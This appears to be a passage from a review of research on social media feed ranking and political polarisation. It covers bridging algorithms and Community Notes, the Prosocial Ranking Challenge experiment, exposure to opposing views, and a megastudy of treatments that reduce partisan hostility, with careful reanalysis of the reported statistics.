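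Other projects have used similar rules outside the feed. Wojcik and colleagues mention a "bipartisanship leaderboard" of Twitter users whose tweets both Democrats and Republicans liked. Polis is a discussion tool that has been used for public consultations in Taiwan. It groups participants by how they vote on each other's comments, then highlights the comments that all the groups support. However, people who join a consultation have agreed to look for common ground, and people scrolling through X may not have that aim.

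Ovadya argues that companies could gain from bridging even if engagement fell at first. Advertisers may prefer a calmer platform, and a feed that rewards fewer attacks could reduce the cost of removing them. Meta pays one contractor more than $500 million a year for this work. But the savings are uncertain, and a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's engagement has little reason to wait for them.

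### A laboratory test of five rankings

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) compared bridging with other ways of choosing posts. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, the study also appeared in 2026 in the proceedings of CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

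First, 497 Americans voted up or down on 72 short arguments about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts that events would soon settle, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 995 people then gave their opinion on each topic on a scale from 0 to 100, read three of the arguments and gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five ways of choosing the arguments:

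- **Random:** any three.
- **Engagement:** those with the most votes, up or down.
- **Personalised engagement:** those with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
- **Bridging:** those with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- **Intelligence-based:** those that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side tended to pass over, in the hope of showing people inconvenient facts.

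To measure consensus, the researchers drew many groups of 100 people from each condition and checked how far each group's opinions had moved together or apart. The table shows how often opinions converged more in a group with the bridging feed than in a group with another feed, averaged over the three matters of opinion. A figure above 50 percent favours the bridging feed.

| Bridging compared with | Bridging did better |
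|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% |
| Engagement | 38% |
| Random | 35% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% |

Bridging beat the ranking most like that of real platforms, which supports Ovadya's proposal, but lost to all the others. The intelligence-based feed, which was meant to improve forecasts, beat random selection, personalised engagement and bridging on the accuracy of each group's average forecast, but beat ordinary engagement ranking only 17 percent of the time. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports that this feed beat "engagement-based ranking" without mentioning that this was true only of personalised engagement ranking.

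People shown the personalised feed gave posts more upvotes and rated them more insightful than any other group did, but their opinions also moved furthest apart and their forecasts were the least accurate. Platforms that judge a feed by user satisfaction could miss these effects.

The bridging rule in this experiment may have been too weak to show what bridging can do, because it rewarded balance rather than approval. An argument with 3 upvotes from each side would rank above one with 90 from liberals and 80 from conservatives, although the second is plainly the better bridge. The model behind Community Notes would rank the second higher. The effects also varied a lot by topic, and each condition had only about 200 people. Drawing thousands of groups from the same 200 doesn't show how much the results would change with 200 different people.

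### Bland posts and hidden divides

A platform that rewards whatever both sides like may fill up with puppy videos, which Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge would earn plenty of diverse approval without improving political debate. In the laboratory, people found the bridging posts more insightful than the posts with the most votes, but all of those posts were arguments about a set topic. A platform could copy that condition by comparing posts only with others on the same subject. Ruth would still see as many posts about immigration as before, but those that appealed to both sides would come first.

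Rewarding approval across one divide can also hide another. Wojcik and colleagues gave their model a single scale because a second one barely improved its predictions, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.073. They had only about 15,000 notes and expected to add scales later. X now has about 3 million notes, but Laprevotte still describes the main model as dividing raters into two poles. Suppose homeowners in both parties like a post that calls tenants a nuisance. The post would have support from both ends of the scale, so the model would treat it as a bridge. Ovadya and Thorburn give a more serious example, in which people on the left and right share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority.

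Polis reduces this problem by sorting people into two to five groups instead of placing them on one line. A feed could do the same, but a post would then need reactions from every group, and Community Notes already struggles to get enough ratings from two groups. Someone would also have to decide which divides matter. For example, anglers and people who never fish may react very differently to a post about trout, but few people would want a feed that tries to reconcile them.

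### Organised raters

A system that counts approval from opponents gives people a reason to coordinate their ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes one attempt. An account called Shadow of Ezra posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs, and a note refuting it reached "helpful" status about three hours later. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. After about a day, the note lost its "helpful" status. Researchers found at least twenty more such appeals by this account and one other. The timing suggests the appeal worked, though the note might have lost support anyway.

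*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested X's public code on simulated raters and notes. Because the researchers knew which notes were helpful, they could see when the system got it wrong. According to Laprevotte, a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters can suppress helpful notes in simulations. Other research found that accounts could influence the result by pretending to agree across party lines.

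X has added defences that the basic formula lacks. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists software that looks for groups of accounts that rate together, a model that predicts whether a note will lose its status, and a waiting period to collect more ratings. The 2022 system also ignored raters whose early judgments too often differed from the eventual result. Such a filter removes careless and dishonest raters, but also honest raters who are often in the minority. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose giving reliable raters more influence instead of weighting everyone who passes the filter equally.

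Bridging can be manipulated, but so can engagement ranking, which people exploit by buying likes. An organised group may find bridging harder to exploit, because loyal supporters can't raise a post very far by themselves. Blocking a post is easier. In the simplified example, a group can keep any note unpublished by persuading its whole side to vote no.

### Divisive truths and minority causes

The formula can also block an accurate note when nobody cheats, because no amount of support from one side will publish a note that nearly everyone on the other side rejects. Poynter (2024) reports that fewer than 6 percent of about 15,000 notes reached helpful status in the three days before the 2024 US election. The top-rated notes addressed questions such as whether French has a word for "toes". The formula doesn't fully explain this, because only about 13 percent of the notes written in those days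 were about the election.

Burton and colleagues argue that consensus can be the wrong goal for factual questions. Whether the sea will rise by more than a foot this century has a right answer, and the answer both parties find comfortable may be wrong. The record on vaccine notes suggests that cross-party approval and accuracy often go together, at least among people who volunteer to check facts. But that record covers only the notes X published, not the true ones that one side voted down. A platform that aims for accuracy therefore needs some other way to bring important facts to people's attention, such as professional fact-checks.

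Clyde (2022) objected to an early version of Ovadya's proposal in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. Ovadya and Thorburn take this kind of criticism seriously, noting arguments that conflict, even destructive conflict, can drive social change, and that people should not try to build bridges to groups that reject human rights. Suppose the deaf residents of Ruth's town demand an interpreter at every council meeting, and most people in both parties think it costs too much. The deaf residents' posts would get little approval from either side and rank low. Under engagement ranking, an angry argument about the cost might at least have made the demand known.

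Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging aims to make conflict more productive, not to end it, and that people can approve of a post without agreeing with it. Ovadya adds that every ranking favours somebody. Both replies are fair, but they don't help the deaf residents if their neighbours press "like" only when they agree. A platform could reserve some places in the feed for posts that matter greatly to a small group, but it would have to decide which groups qualify.

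Success is also hard to define. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention made people less hostile to the other party but more supportive of political violence. A bridging feed with the same effect would look successful if it were judged only by the feeling thermometer.

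## Five alternative feeds tested for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feeds on users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. It measured warmth towards the other party and support for political violence. On average, the feeds reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 SD and did not measurably change support for violence. They also made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation.

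### An open contest

The organisers, based at the University of California, Berkeley, invited other researchers to design the feeds and offered $60,000 in prizes. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the judges wanted a plausible theory of how different posts would change people, and an effect large enough to detect. A feed also had to be mild enough that participants would not quit, because the comparison fails if more people quit one feed than another.

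The Prosocial Ranking Challenge received 21 entries and named eight finalists. The organisers tested three of them and added two feeds built on Google's Perspective software. Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective, helped pay for testing those two. One finalist that wasn't tested would have warned users against scrolling further whenever it ran out of good posts.

### How the extension worked

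Participants installed a Chrome extension that worked much like the one in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. On X, it sent the text of the first 50 posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder the posts, remove some or add others. Advertisements and posts without text kept their places, and everything after the first 50 stayed in X's order. Because Facebook sends posts in groups of five, the extension handled 10 Facebook posts first and another 35 in the background.

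The server always took half a second to respond, even for the control group, whose posts came back unchanged, so a slower feed can't explain differences between the groups. For each person's first two weeks, the extension changed no posts and gradually lengthened the delay, which let people get used to it and gave the researchers a record of their normal behaviour.

### What each feed did to a user's posts

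Uprank Bridging ordered posts and comments by the average of six Perspective scores: reasoning, personal story, compassion, respect, curiosity and "affinity" (references to shared interests or outlook). In Ruth's feed, a neighbour's account of caring for a father with dementia would probably have moved up, especially if it ended by asking how other families manage. The average post moved by about 30 percent of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50. The researchers dropped a seventh score, for nuance, after finding that it mostly rewarded long comments.

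Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (Downrank Toxic for short) started from the same average and subtracted penalties. Toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity made up half of the total penalty. Fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation made up the other half. A post calling Republican voters idiots would have ranked lower. Anger alone drew a much smaller penalty. If the post in which the prisoner's sister wrote that the sheriff belongs in prison scored equally high for personal story and moral outrage, it would have lost only a third as much for the outrage as it gained for the story. It might still have lost further points for insulting or blaming people.

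Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts in a feed. The language model GPT-4o chose the replacements from 647 accounts, pages and forums, looking for posts that contradict what people expect of each party. One example the researchers gave the model was Texas producing more solar energy than California. The feed could also show Ruth a post she would disagree with from a source she usually agrees with, or the reverse.

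Diverse Approval replaced every post about politics or social issues with one that both parties should value. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each candidate from 1 to 5 as an average Democrat and an average Republican might, and a post needed at least 3 from both. Ruth might have seen a governor thanking the crews who reopened a flooded highway. Unlike Community Notes, which uses ratings from real people, this feed used a model's estimates, and the researchers did not systematically check them. A poor result for Diverse Approval is therefore weak evidence against ranking by real approval from both sides.

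Add News kept the existing posts and added others from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable. The added posts made up at most 15 percent of what a user saw in a day. A quarter of the pool came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. Software then picked the posts closest in subject to the user's recent feed, so someone who reads about vegetable gardens might have received a report on new pesticide rules. The software did not restore the political balance, so some users may have received a less balanced selection than the pool offered.

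### Who took part, and for how long

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey. To qualify, they had to use at least one of the three platforms and do at least 30 percent of their social media use on a computer. The extension was installed by 17,095 people, and the researchers analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. About 2,700 people were in the control group, and each alternative feed had between 1,300 and 1,450. Recruitment cost over $400,000, most of it spent on finding people rather than paying them for answers.

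The six months run from August 2024, when most participants were joining, to February 2025. No feed ran that long before the final survey. The two bridging feeds started on 6 September. Software delays held back the three contest winners until 5 or 6 October on X and Reddit and 21 October on Facebook. The researchers surveyed people in the week before the election and again from 10 to 20 January, when the contest winners had been running for a little over three months on X and Reddit and less than three on Facebook.

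Stray and colleagues suggest that they measured effects after users had adjusted to the new rankings, which they say takes about three months. That is reasonable for the two bridging feeds in January. But the estimates combine both surveys, and more people answered the first (5,700) than the one in January (3,739), so most of the answers about the contest winners came within about a month of those feeds starting.

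### Average effects of the five feeds

The table gives the effects for all five feeds together, as the researchers had planned. The 95 percent confidence intervals were calculated from the standard errors in the paper's supplement.

| Outcome | Change compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 SD | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Gap on the feeling thermometer | −1.5 points | −3.0 to +0.1 |
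| Social trust (0 to 100) | +1.7 points | +0.1 to +3.3 |
| Reported experience of the platforms | −0.038 SD | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Time on Facebook, per day | −0.37 minutes | −0.62 to −0.11 |
| Time on Reddit, per day | −0.20 minutes | −0.34 to −0.05 |
| Time on X, per day | +0.32 minutes | +0.17 to +0.47 |

The polarisation measure combines the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends in each party. On average, participants rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other, so a fall of 1.5 points leaves a gap of about 39. The researchers compare this fall to reversing two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, which has averaged 0.6 points a year. The confidence interval runs from a reduction equal to about five years of that rise to a slight increase in polarisation. The thermometer result therefore falls just short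 of the usual threshold for significance, though the combined measure passes it.

Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, and the two changes contributed about equally to the combined measure. Neither change is significant on its own. Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-point thermometer change as similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, but the earlier figure measured only warmth towards the other party. If the thermometer change split the same way as the combined measure, warmth towards the other party rose by about 0.7 points.

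For the experience measure, people reported whether they had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen content they considered bad for the world on each platform. People who received the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences overall.

The feeds had no significant effect on empathy towards the out-group, well-being, news knowledge, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how much violence the other party would support. The interval for support for violence runs from −0.015 to 0.055 SD, so the feeds could have increased it slightly but are unlikely to have reduced it by more than a very small amount. The interval for news knowledge is more than twice as wide, from −0.11 to 0.07 SD, so that null result is less informative.

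### Time spent on the platforms

The paper's title promises less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which fits X better than Facebook or Reddit. Time spent fell by 6 or 7 percent on Facebook and by about 11 percent on Reddit, but rose by about 11 percent on X. Participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site on their computers, so these percentages represent small changes in minutes. The fall on Facebook is close to the 9 percent fall in the 2022 toxicity experiment, which hid toxic posts there.

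The paper does not discuss a problem with its pooled figures for time. For each platform, they are almost identical to the figures for the two bridging feeds alone, although the other three feeds had different effects. For X, the pooled figure is 0.32 minutes, but the average of the five separate estimates is 0.13. The statistical model is probably the cause. It compares people who joined on the same day and, on any given date, were equally far into the experiment. For most of the control group, it counts the experiment as starting in early September, so there is almost nobody to compare with people whose feeds changed in October. The survey results come from a simpler model and don't have this problem, since the pooled −0.027 SD matches the average of the five feeds.

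*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's own summary, says that nobody knows why X differed. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, guesses that X had made its feed so infuriating that the new feeds were a relief, while Facebook and Reddit had not yet gone that far. Diverse Approval doesn't fit this explanation well. It replaced political posts on X with ones that both parties should like, which should also have been a relief, but it cut time on X by half a minute a day, or about 17 percent.

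### Comparing the feeds

Asterisks mark results that are significant at the usual threshold. Changes in time are in minutes per day.

| Feed | Polarisation (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Experience (SD) | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.075 to −0.009 | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
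| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.077 to −0.011 | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

Only Downrank Toxic and Add News significantly reduced polarisation, but this does not show that they work better than the other three feeds. All five intervals include the average effect of −0.027 SD, so the data are consistent with every feed having the same effect. The researchers say that the feeds in the first two rows are not statistically distinguishable, so the results do not establish that moving toxic posts down is what matters. They suggest only that demoting some content may be important.

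Downrank Toxic has the best overall record. It reduced polarisation, increased social trust and did not significantly worsen people's experience. However, it reduced time spent on Facebook as much as most of the other feeds did, and the interval for its effect on experience includes a decline larger than the average one.

Add News reduced polarisation about as much, close to the 0.03 SD that an earlier experiment found when people subscribed to news outlets from the other political side. It was designed mainly to inform people, but their news knowledge did not improve. It also worsened users' experience more than any other feed did. Stray and colleagues suggest this may be because news is often unpleasant. According to the project's summary, the team also ran the experiment without first testing the feeds on users and refining them.

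Challenging Stereotypes did almost as badly on experience. The feed replaced political posts that people might have valued with posts from accounts they did not follow, and people can find it annoying to be contradicted, even correctly. Its designers hoped to correct exaggerated ideas about how extreme the other party's supporters are, but participants' estimates of the other party's support for violence rose by 0.072 SD, just short of statistical significance.

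### How firm the results are

The researchers registered ten primary outcomes before the experiment began, and the paper reports significant effects on three of them: polarisation, experience and time. The registered plan, Beknazar-Yuzbashev's *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), defined time as the total across all three platforms and listed time on each platform as a further analysis. Total time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which is not significant, so only polarisation and experience changed significantly under the plan's definition. The plan also counted meaningful connections and experiences as two outcomes, but the paper merges them because the questions come from a single questionnaire.

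If none of the feeds had any effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40 percent of the time. The paper reports no correction for this. A simple, strict correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by ten, to 0.005. The result for experience passes, with a p-value of about 0.002, but the result for polarisation does not, at about 0.02. Social trust, a secondary outcome, would also fail. Four of the five feeds were designed to change polarisation, so this correction may be too strict for that outcome. Even so, the evidence for the harm to experience is stronger than the evidence for the benefit to polarisation, so an analyst who accepts the benefit has to accept the harm too.

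Stray and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that all five estimates for polarisation are in the same direction. This is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because every feed was compared with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarised for unrelated reasons, all five feeds would appear to reduce polarisation.

The organisers had planned from the start to pool the feeds, and without pooling the experiment would have been too small. They had expected about 1,500 people per feed to be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, but the effects were less than half that size. The pooled result shows whether changes designed by informed researchers can reduce polarisation at all, but not which change a platform should make. It also doesn't support Stafford's suggestion that most alternatives to the present ranking would be an improvement, since these five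 came from experts who were mostly trying to reduce polarisation, and newest-first order on Facebook did not reduce it.

About 7,700 people who installed the extension are missing from the analysis. Those who removed it in the first week left before the researchers had changed any posts, so the new feeds can't have driven them away. Later losses could have biased the results, because only 53 percent of the remaining participants answered at least one follow-up survey, and 40 percent answered the one in January. Response rates were nearly the same for every feed, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of people had stayed in different groups. However, people who answer a survey months later may respond to feeds differently from those who don't.

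The sample leaned Democratic (62 percent, including independents closer to the Democrats), but this probably does not explain the fall in polarisation, which was about the same size in both parties. Only Democrats, however, reported a significantly worse experience. News knowledge fell by 0.15 SD among Republicans and did not change significantly among Democrats, so the feeds may have reduced Republicans' knowledge despite the null result for the whole sample. The researchers made about two dozen such comparisons between groups, and some differences of this kind will be due to chance.

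X may also have contributed more to the fall in polarisation than Facebook or Reddit. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the changes, polarisation fell by only 0.015 SD, which is not significant. This estimate is too imprecise to show that the feeds failed to reduce polarisation on Facebook and Reddit. But Piccardi and colleagues also found their effect on X, and there was none in the 2020 experiments on Facebook.

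### Whether a whole platform would see larger effects

Stray and colleagues expect that polarisation would fall more if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone, partly because the extension worked only on computers. Participants used the three sites on computers for an average of about 8.5 minutes a day, while more than half said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media in total, so most of what they saw was unchanged. A feed that also ran on their phones would probably have a larger effect, but the experiment doesn't show how the effect grows with exposure. Ten times as much exposure might produce only twice the effect.

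They also expect people who become less hostile to share less hostile material, which would improve their friends' feeds. The 2022 toxicity experiment supports part of this, because people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones. The new experiment could test it again, because the researchers collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote. They had planned to measure how toxic these were but have left that for a companion study. According to the project's summary, they plan at least two more papers from the data, and they also plan to analyze the individual feeds separately.

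The remaining reason is that politicians, journalists and other authors would write differently if the ranking rewarded different posts. An experiment on a few thousand people can't test this. Authors might become more constructive, or they might learn to write whatever the software scores highly. Under the weights in Downrank Toxic, a politician could open an attack on immigrants with a touching story about a constituent, and the score for the story would add three times as much to the post's total as an equally high outrage score would subtract.

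The project's summary goes further and calls the effects of a changed algorithm "permanent, and potentially compounding". The paper gives one estimate for both surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew between November and January. Nobody surveyed participants after the feeds were switched off. One-off exercises meant to reduce polarisation have a larger average effect, 5.4 points, but it tends to fade. A platform could keep a new ranking running indefinitely, so a small effect might last as long as the ranking did, if people didn't get used to it.

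Other researchers will soon find it harder to repeat the test of the two bridging feeds because it used Perspective API, which will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to the software's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Budak (2026), one of the project's researchers, lists the project's reliance on toxicity scores among its difficulties in the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will offer similar feeds to Bluesky users. Users will have to choose these feeds, so the people who most enjoy hostile arguments may never try one.

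## Opposing views and content made to build empathy

Most alternative feeds reorder existing posts. A platform could also change the content by adding opposing views or showing material made to improve people's feelings about their opponents.

Adding opposing views to people's feeds has had small effects. In an experiment on Twitter, it made Republicans slightly more conservative, and in a much larger experiment on Facebook, it made people very slightly less hostile. Short videos and texts about likeable opponents have reduced hostility by as much as 10 points on a 100-point scale, but most of the improvement disappears within two weeks. Researchers disagree about whether people who feel warmer towards the other party become more committed to democratic rules.

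### When contact reduces prejudice

These remedies draw on contact theory, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). Allport argued that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice if the two sides have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it and have the support of authorities or custom. Suppose a river is rising and the mayor asks everyone on Ruth's street to fill sandbags. Ruth and the Republican next door work together as equals to prevent a flood, and afterwards she may think better of her neighbour and perhaps of Republicans in general. Contact usually reduces prejudice, but few experiments have tested forms of it that could reach millions of people.

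A feed rarely meets these conditions. When Ruth reads a Republican senator's post, the senator has a million followers and she has ninety. They have no task in common, and their replies compete for likes in front of an audience. Bail, Argyle and colleagues point out in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018) that earlier research on contact had studied people who met in person. Online, anonymity may make people ruder, and they can't see the facial expressions that might stop an argument from getting worse.

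Even in conversation, the topic matters. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* reports an experiment with pairs of people from opposite parties. Those who told each other about their perfect day became 0.41 SD warmer towards the other party than a placebo group. Those asked to discuss their party preferences did not become significantly warmer. Political talk did better in Britain. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that a discussion raised sympathy for the other side's supporters by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale, though by less when the partners disagreed. A feed mostly shows Ruth what Republicans think about politics and seldom shows her their everyday lives.

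### Two experiments with opposing views

In October 2017, Bail and colleagues surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week on how far they agreed with ten policy statements. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from the other side, drawn from a list of 4,176 political accounts, including those of politicians, commentators, news organisations and nonprofit groups. To encourage people to read the messages, the researchers paid up to $18 more for weekly quizzes. The account also posted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it before each quiz, and about half of its followers could identify the animal.

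Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than those who did not, or about 0.11 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about 0.03 to 0.21 points. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which is not statistically significant.

The researchers also estimate a much larger effect, 0.60 points, for Republicans who answered every quiz question about the tweets correctly. Only 53 people did so, and the estimate assumes that the offer affected nobody else. If people who read the tweets less carefully also became more conservative, 0.60 is too high.

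The Facebook experiment was less intrusive. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) used advertisements to recruit 37,494 American Facebook users for a survey in February and March 2018. At the end of the survey, one randomly chosen group saw buttons for subscribing to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC and The New York Times. Another group saw buttons for conservative outlets, such as Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, and a control group saw none. Levy paid nobody to subscribe, and the survey only explained that subscribing could expose people to new perspectives. Levy found that 48 percent of people offered outlets from the other side subscribed to at least one, compared with 59 percent of people offered outlets from their own side.

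About two months later, 17,635 people completed a second survey. Levy's measure of affective polarisation combined the feeling thermometer with questions such as whether the other party has good ideas. People offered opposing news were 0.03 SD less polarised than people offered like-minded news. The difference was 0.06 SD for people who subscribed because of the offer. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties was 0.58 and 0.96 points smaller, respectively. Political opinions did not measurably change.

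Levy's main comparison is between two kinds of news, so it can't show whether opposing news made people warmer or like-minded news made them colder. Comparing each group with the control group suggests that opposing news made people warmer. But Levy advises caution, because people in the control group were more likely to complete the second survey.

Facebook's ranking also limited how much opposing news people saw. Levy breaks down a person's exposure to an outlet as follows:

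**Exposure = subscription (1 or 0) × outlet's share of the feed × total posts seen**

Levy found that Facebook gave opposing outlets a smaller share of people's feeds than like-minded ones, even after people had subscribed to the opposing outlets. If someone sees 1,000 posts, for example, an outlet with a 2 percent share accounts for 20 of them and one with a 1 percent share accounts for 10. The American Economic Association's *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021) contrasts this with cable television, where providers don't cut Fox News programmes for liberals who watch MSNBC.

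### What could explain the different results

| | Bail and colleagues | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Twitter | Facebook |
| People analysed | 1,239 | 17,635 |
| Source of opposing views | Politicians, commentators, news organisations, nonprofit groups | News outlets |
| How people came to see them | Payment to follow an account whose content they didn't know | Free choice of named outlets |
| Main measure | Policy opinions | Political opinions and feelings about the parties |
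| Result | Republicans more conservative, no significant change among Democrats | Slightly less affective polarisation, no change in opinions |

The result on feelings and the result on opinions can both be true. A Republican might become more conservative after a month of Democrats' tweets without liking Democrats any less. Ruth might read The Wall Street Journal, stay just as liberal and decide that Republicans are less foolish than she thought. But Levy also measured opinions and found no shift, so the experiments still differ on opinions. The Twitter result for Republicans comes from 542 people, and the true effect could be close to zero.

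Who wrote the posts may also matter. Bail and colleagues note that politicians and other prominent figures are more polarised than ordinary voters, so ordinary people's posts might have been received better. They also can't rule out that Republicans were reacting to seeing more political posts of any kind, or more posts by women and members of ethnic minorities, whom the liberal account retweeted.

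A harsher tone doesn't always make feelings worse. According to *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, people who saw extremely partisan news from the other side did not become more negative towards that party's supporters, but they did become colder towards people who disagreed with them on some issues, such as immigration. Researchers who measure only feelings about the parties would miss this change.

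The last difference between the Twitter and Facebook experiments is how much choice people had. "I didn't force anyone to read anything," Levy told the American Economic Association. People who subscribe to an opposing outlet are probably more open to it than those who decline, and they know what will appear in their feed. A platform that inserted the same news into everyone's feed would also reach the people who had declined, which may be one reason the Challenging Stereotypes and Add News feeds worsened people's experience. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell by comparing them which difference mattered most.

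### Which messages reduce hostility

Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison of such content in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They asked academics and campaigners for ideas, received 252, and tested 25 of them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans in an online survey. Participants rated the other party on the feeling thermometer and divided 50 cents between themselves and one of its supporters. The researchers averaged the two measures into a hostility score from 0 to 100.

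Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced hostility, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5 points. The treatments also changed how people behaved, not just their survey answers. People who saw no treatment gave their opponent 17.6 cents, and the treatments raised this by an average of 2.2 cents. The table shows some of the strongest and weakest treatments.

| What participants saw or did | Change in hostility (points) |
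|---|---|
| Watched people with opposing politics get to know each other | −10.5 |
| Read that the media divide an "exhausted majority" of Americans who are tired of conflict | −10.2 |
| Read that both parties share an American identity that includes support for democracy | −9.2 |
| Watched five people talk about what others may miss about them | −9.0 |
| Took a quiz showing how much the parties' policy views overlap | −3.4 |
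| Read about suffering that had shaped an opponent's views | −2.1 |
| Answered political questions as if born into different circumstances | −1.8 |
| Read that their own party would dominate politics for years | +0.6 (not significant) |

The video at the top is a brewery's advertisement, less than four and a half minutes long. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes it in detail. Six people separately give their opinions on subjects such as feminism and climate change, then work in pairs to assemble furniture, which turns out to be a bar. Each pair then watches recordings of the two partners' opinions and finds that they strongly disagree. They can leave or discuss their differences over a beer, and all three pairs stay.

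The pairs meet most of Allport's conditions, since they have equal status, a shared goal and a job that requires them to cooperate. Just watching people get along across a divide was enough to reduce viewers' hostility. A feed can show a video like this much more easily than it can arrange a meeting.

The treatment about suffering used a sympathetic story but reduced hostility by only 2 points. Republicans read about someone who opposed guns because a friend's murderer had obtained one without a proper background check. The effect may have been small because the story introduces the person through a political disagreement, whereas the advertisement shows people working together before they learn each other's politics. This explanation would fit the experiment on perfect days, but Voelkel and colleagues did not test it directly.

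Other treatments corrected false beliefs about opponents. In one, people guessed how many supporters of the other party favoured undemocratic actions, then learned from survey data that few did. This cut their own support for undemocratic practices by 5.8 points, more than any other treatment. Another was a video in which Democrats and Republicans learned that the other side was less extreme and less contemptuous of them than they had thought. It cut support for political violence by 2.8 points, the largest reduction of any treatment. The University of Illinois Chicago, whose psychologists helped create the video, reports that it was one of only five treatments that reduced hostility, antidemocratic attitudes and support for violence.

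Some treatments improved one attitude and worsened another. The "exhausted majority" text greatly reduced hostility but increased support for undemocratic practices. A video about the collapse of democracy showed repression in countries such as Venezuela and Russia, followed by scenes from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for political violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. A platform that measured only one of these attitudes could unknowingly promote a video that worsens another.

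The survey also had an advantage over a feed because it paid people for their attention. On TikTok, many viewers would swipe past the brewery's advertisement before the people in it started building anything. In Jerusalem, researchers worked with a local charity to put daily stories about Palestinian life into the Facebook feeds of Jewish Israelis for two weeks. The posts had no meaningful effect on them.

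### How quickly the effects fade

Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 participants again about two weeks later. They followed up ten treatments that had reduced hostility, including the seven strongest, and six of the ten still had a significant effect. On average, about a third of the original reduction in hostility remained, compared with only 7 percent of the reduction in support for undemocratic practices.

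*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) reports that three-quarters of the effect disappeared within a week and nearly all of it within two. About 1.4 points would remain after a week. For comparison, hostility between the parties rose by 7 percent between the 2016 and 2020 elections.

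The researchers then tried to strengthen the effect. In one experiment, with 3,500 people, they gave some participants several treatments in one sitting. In another, with more than 5,000, they repeated a treatment over time. Neither approach produced substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions in hostility.

This is a problem for using feeds to deliver such content. Voelkel and colleagues had suggested that feeds might succeed where a single online session fails, because they can repeat a message. The booster experiment suggests that Ruth's warmth would not build up if she saw a video about a likeable Republican every week. But constant exposure, like a permanent change of ranking, might keep hostility slightly lower.

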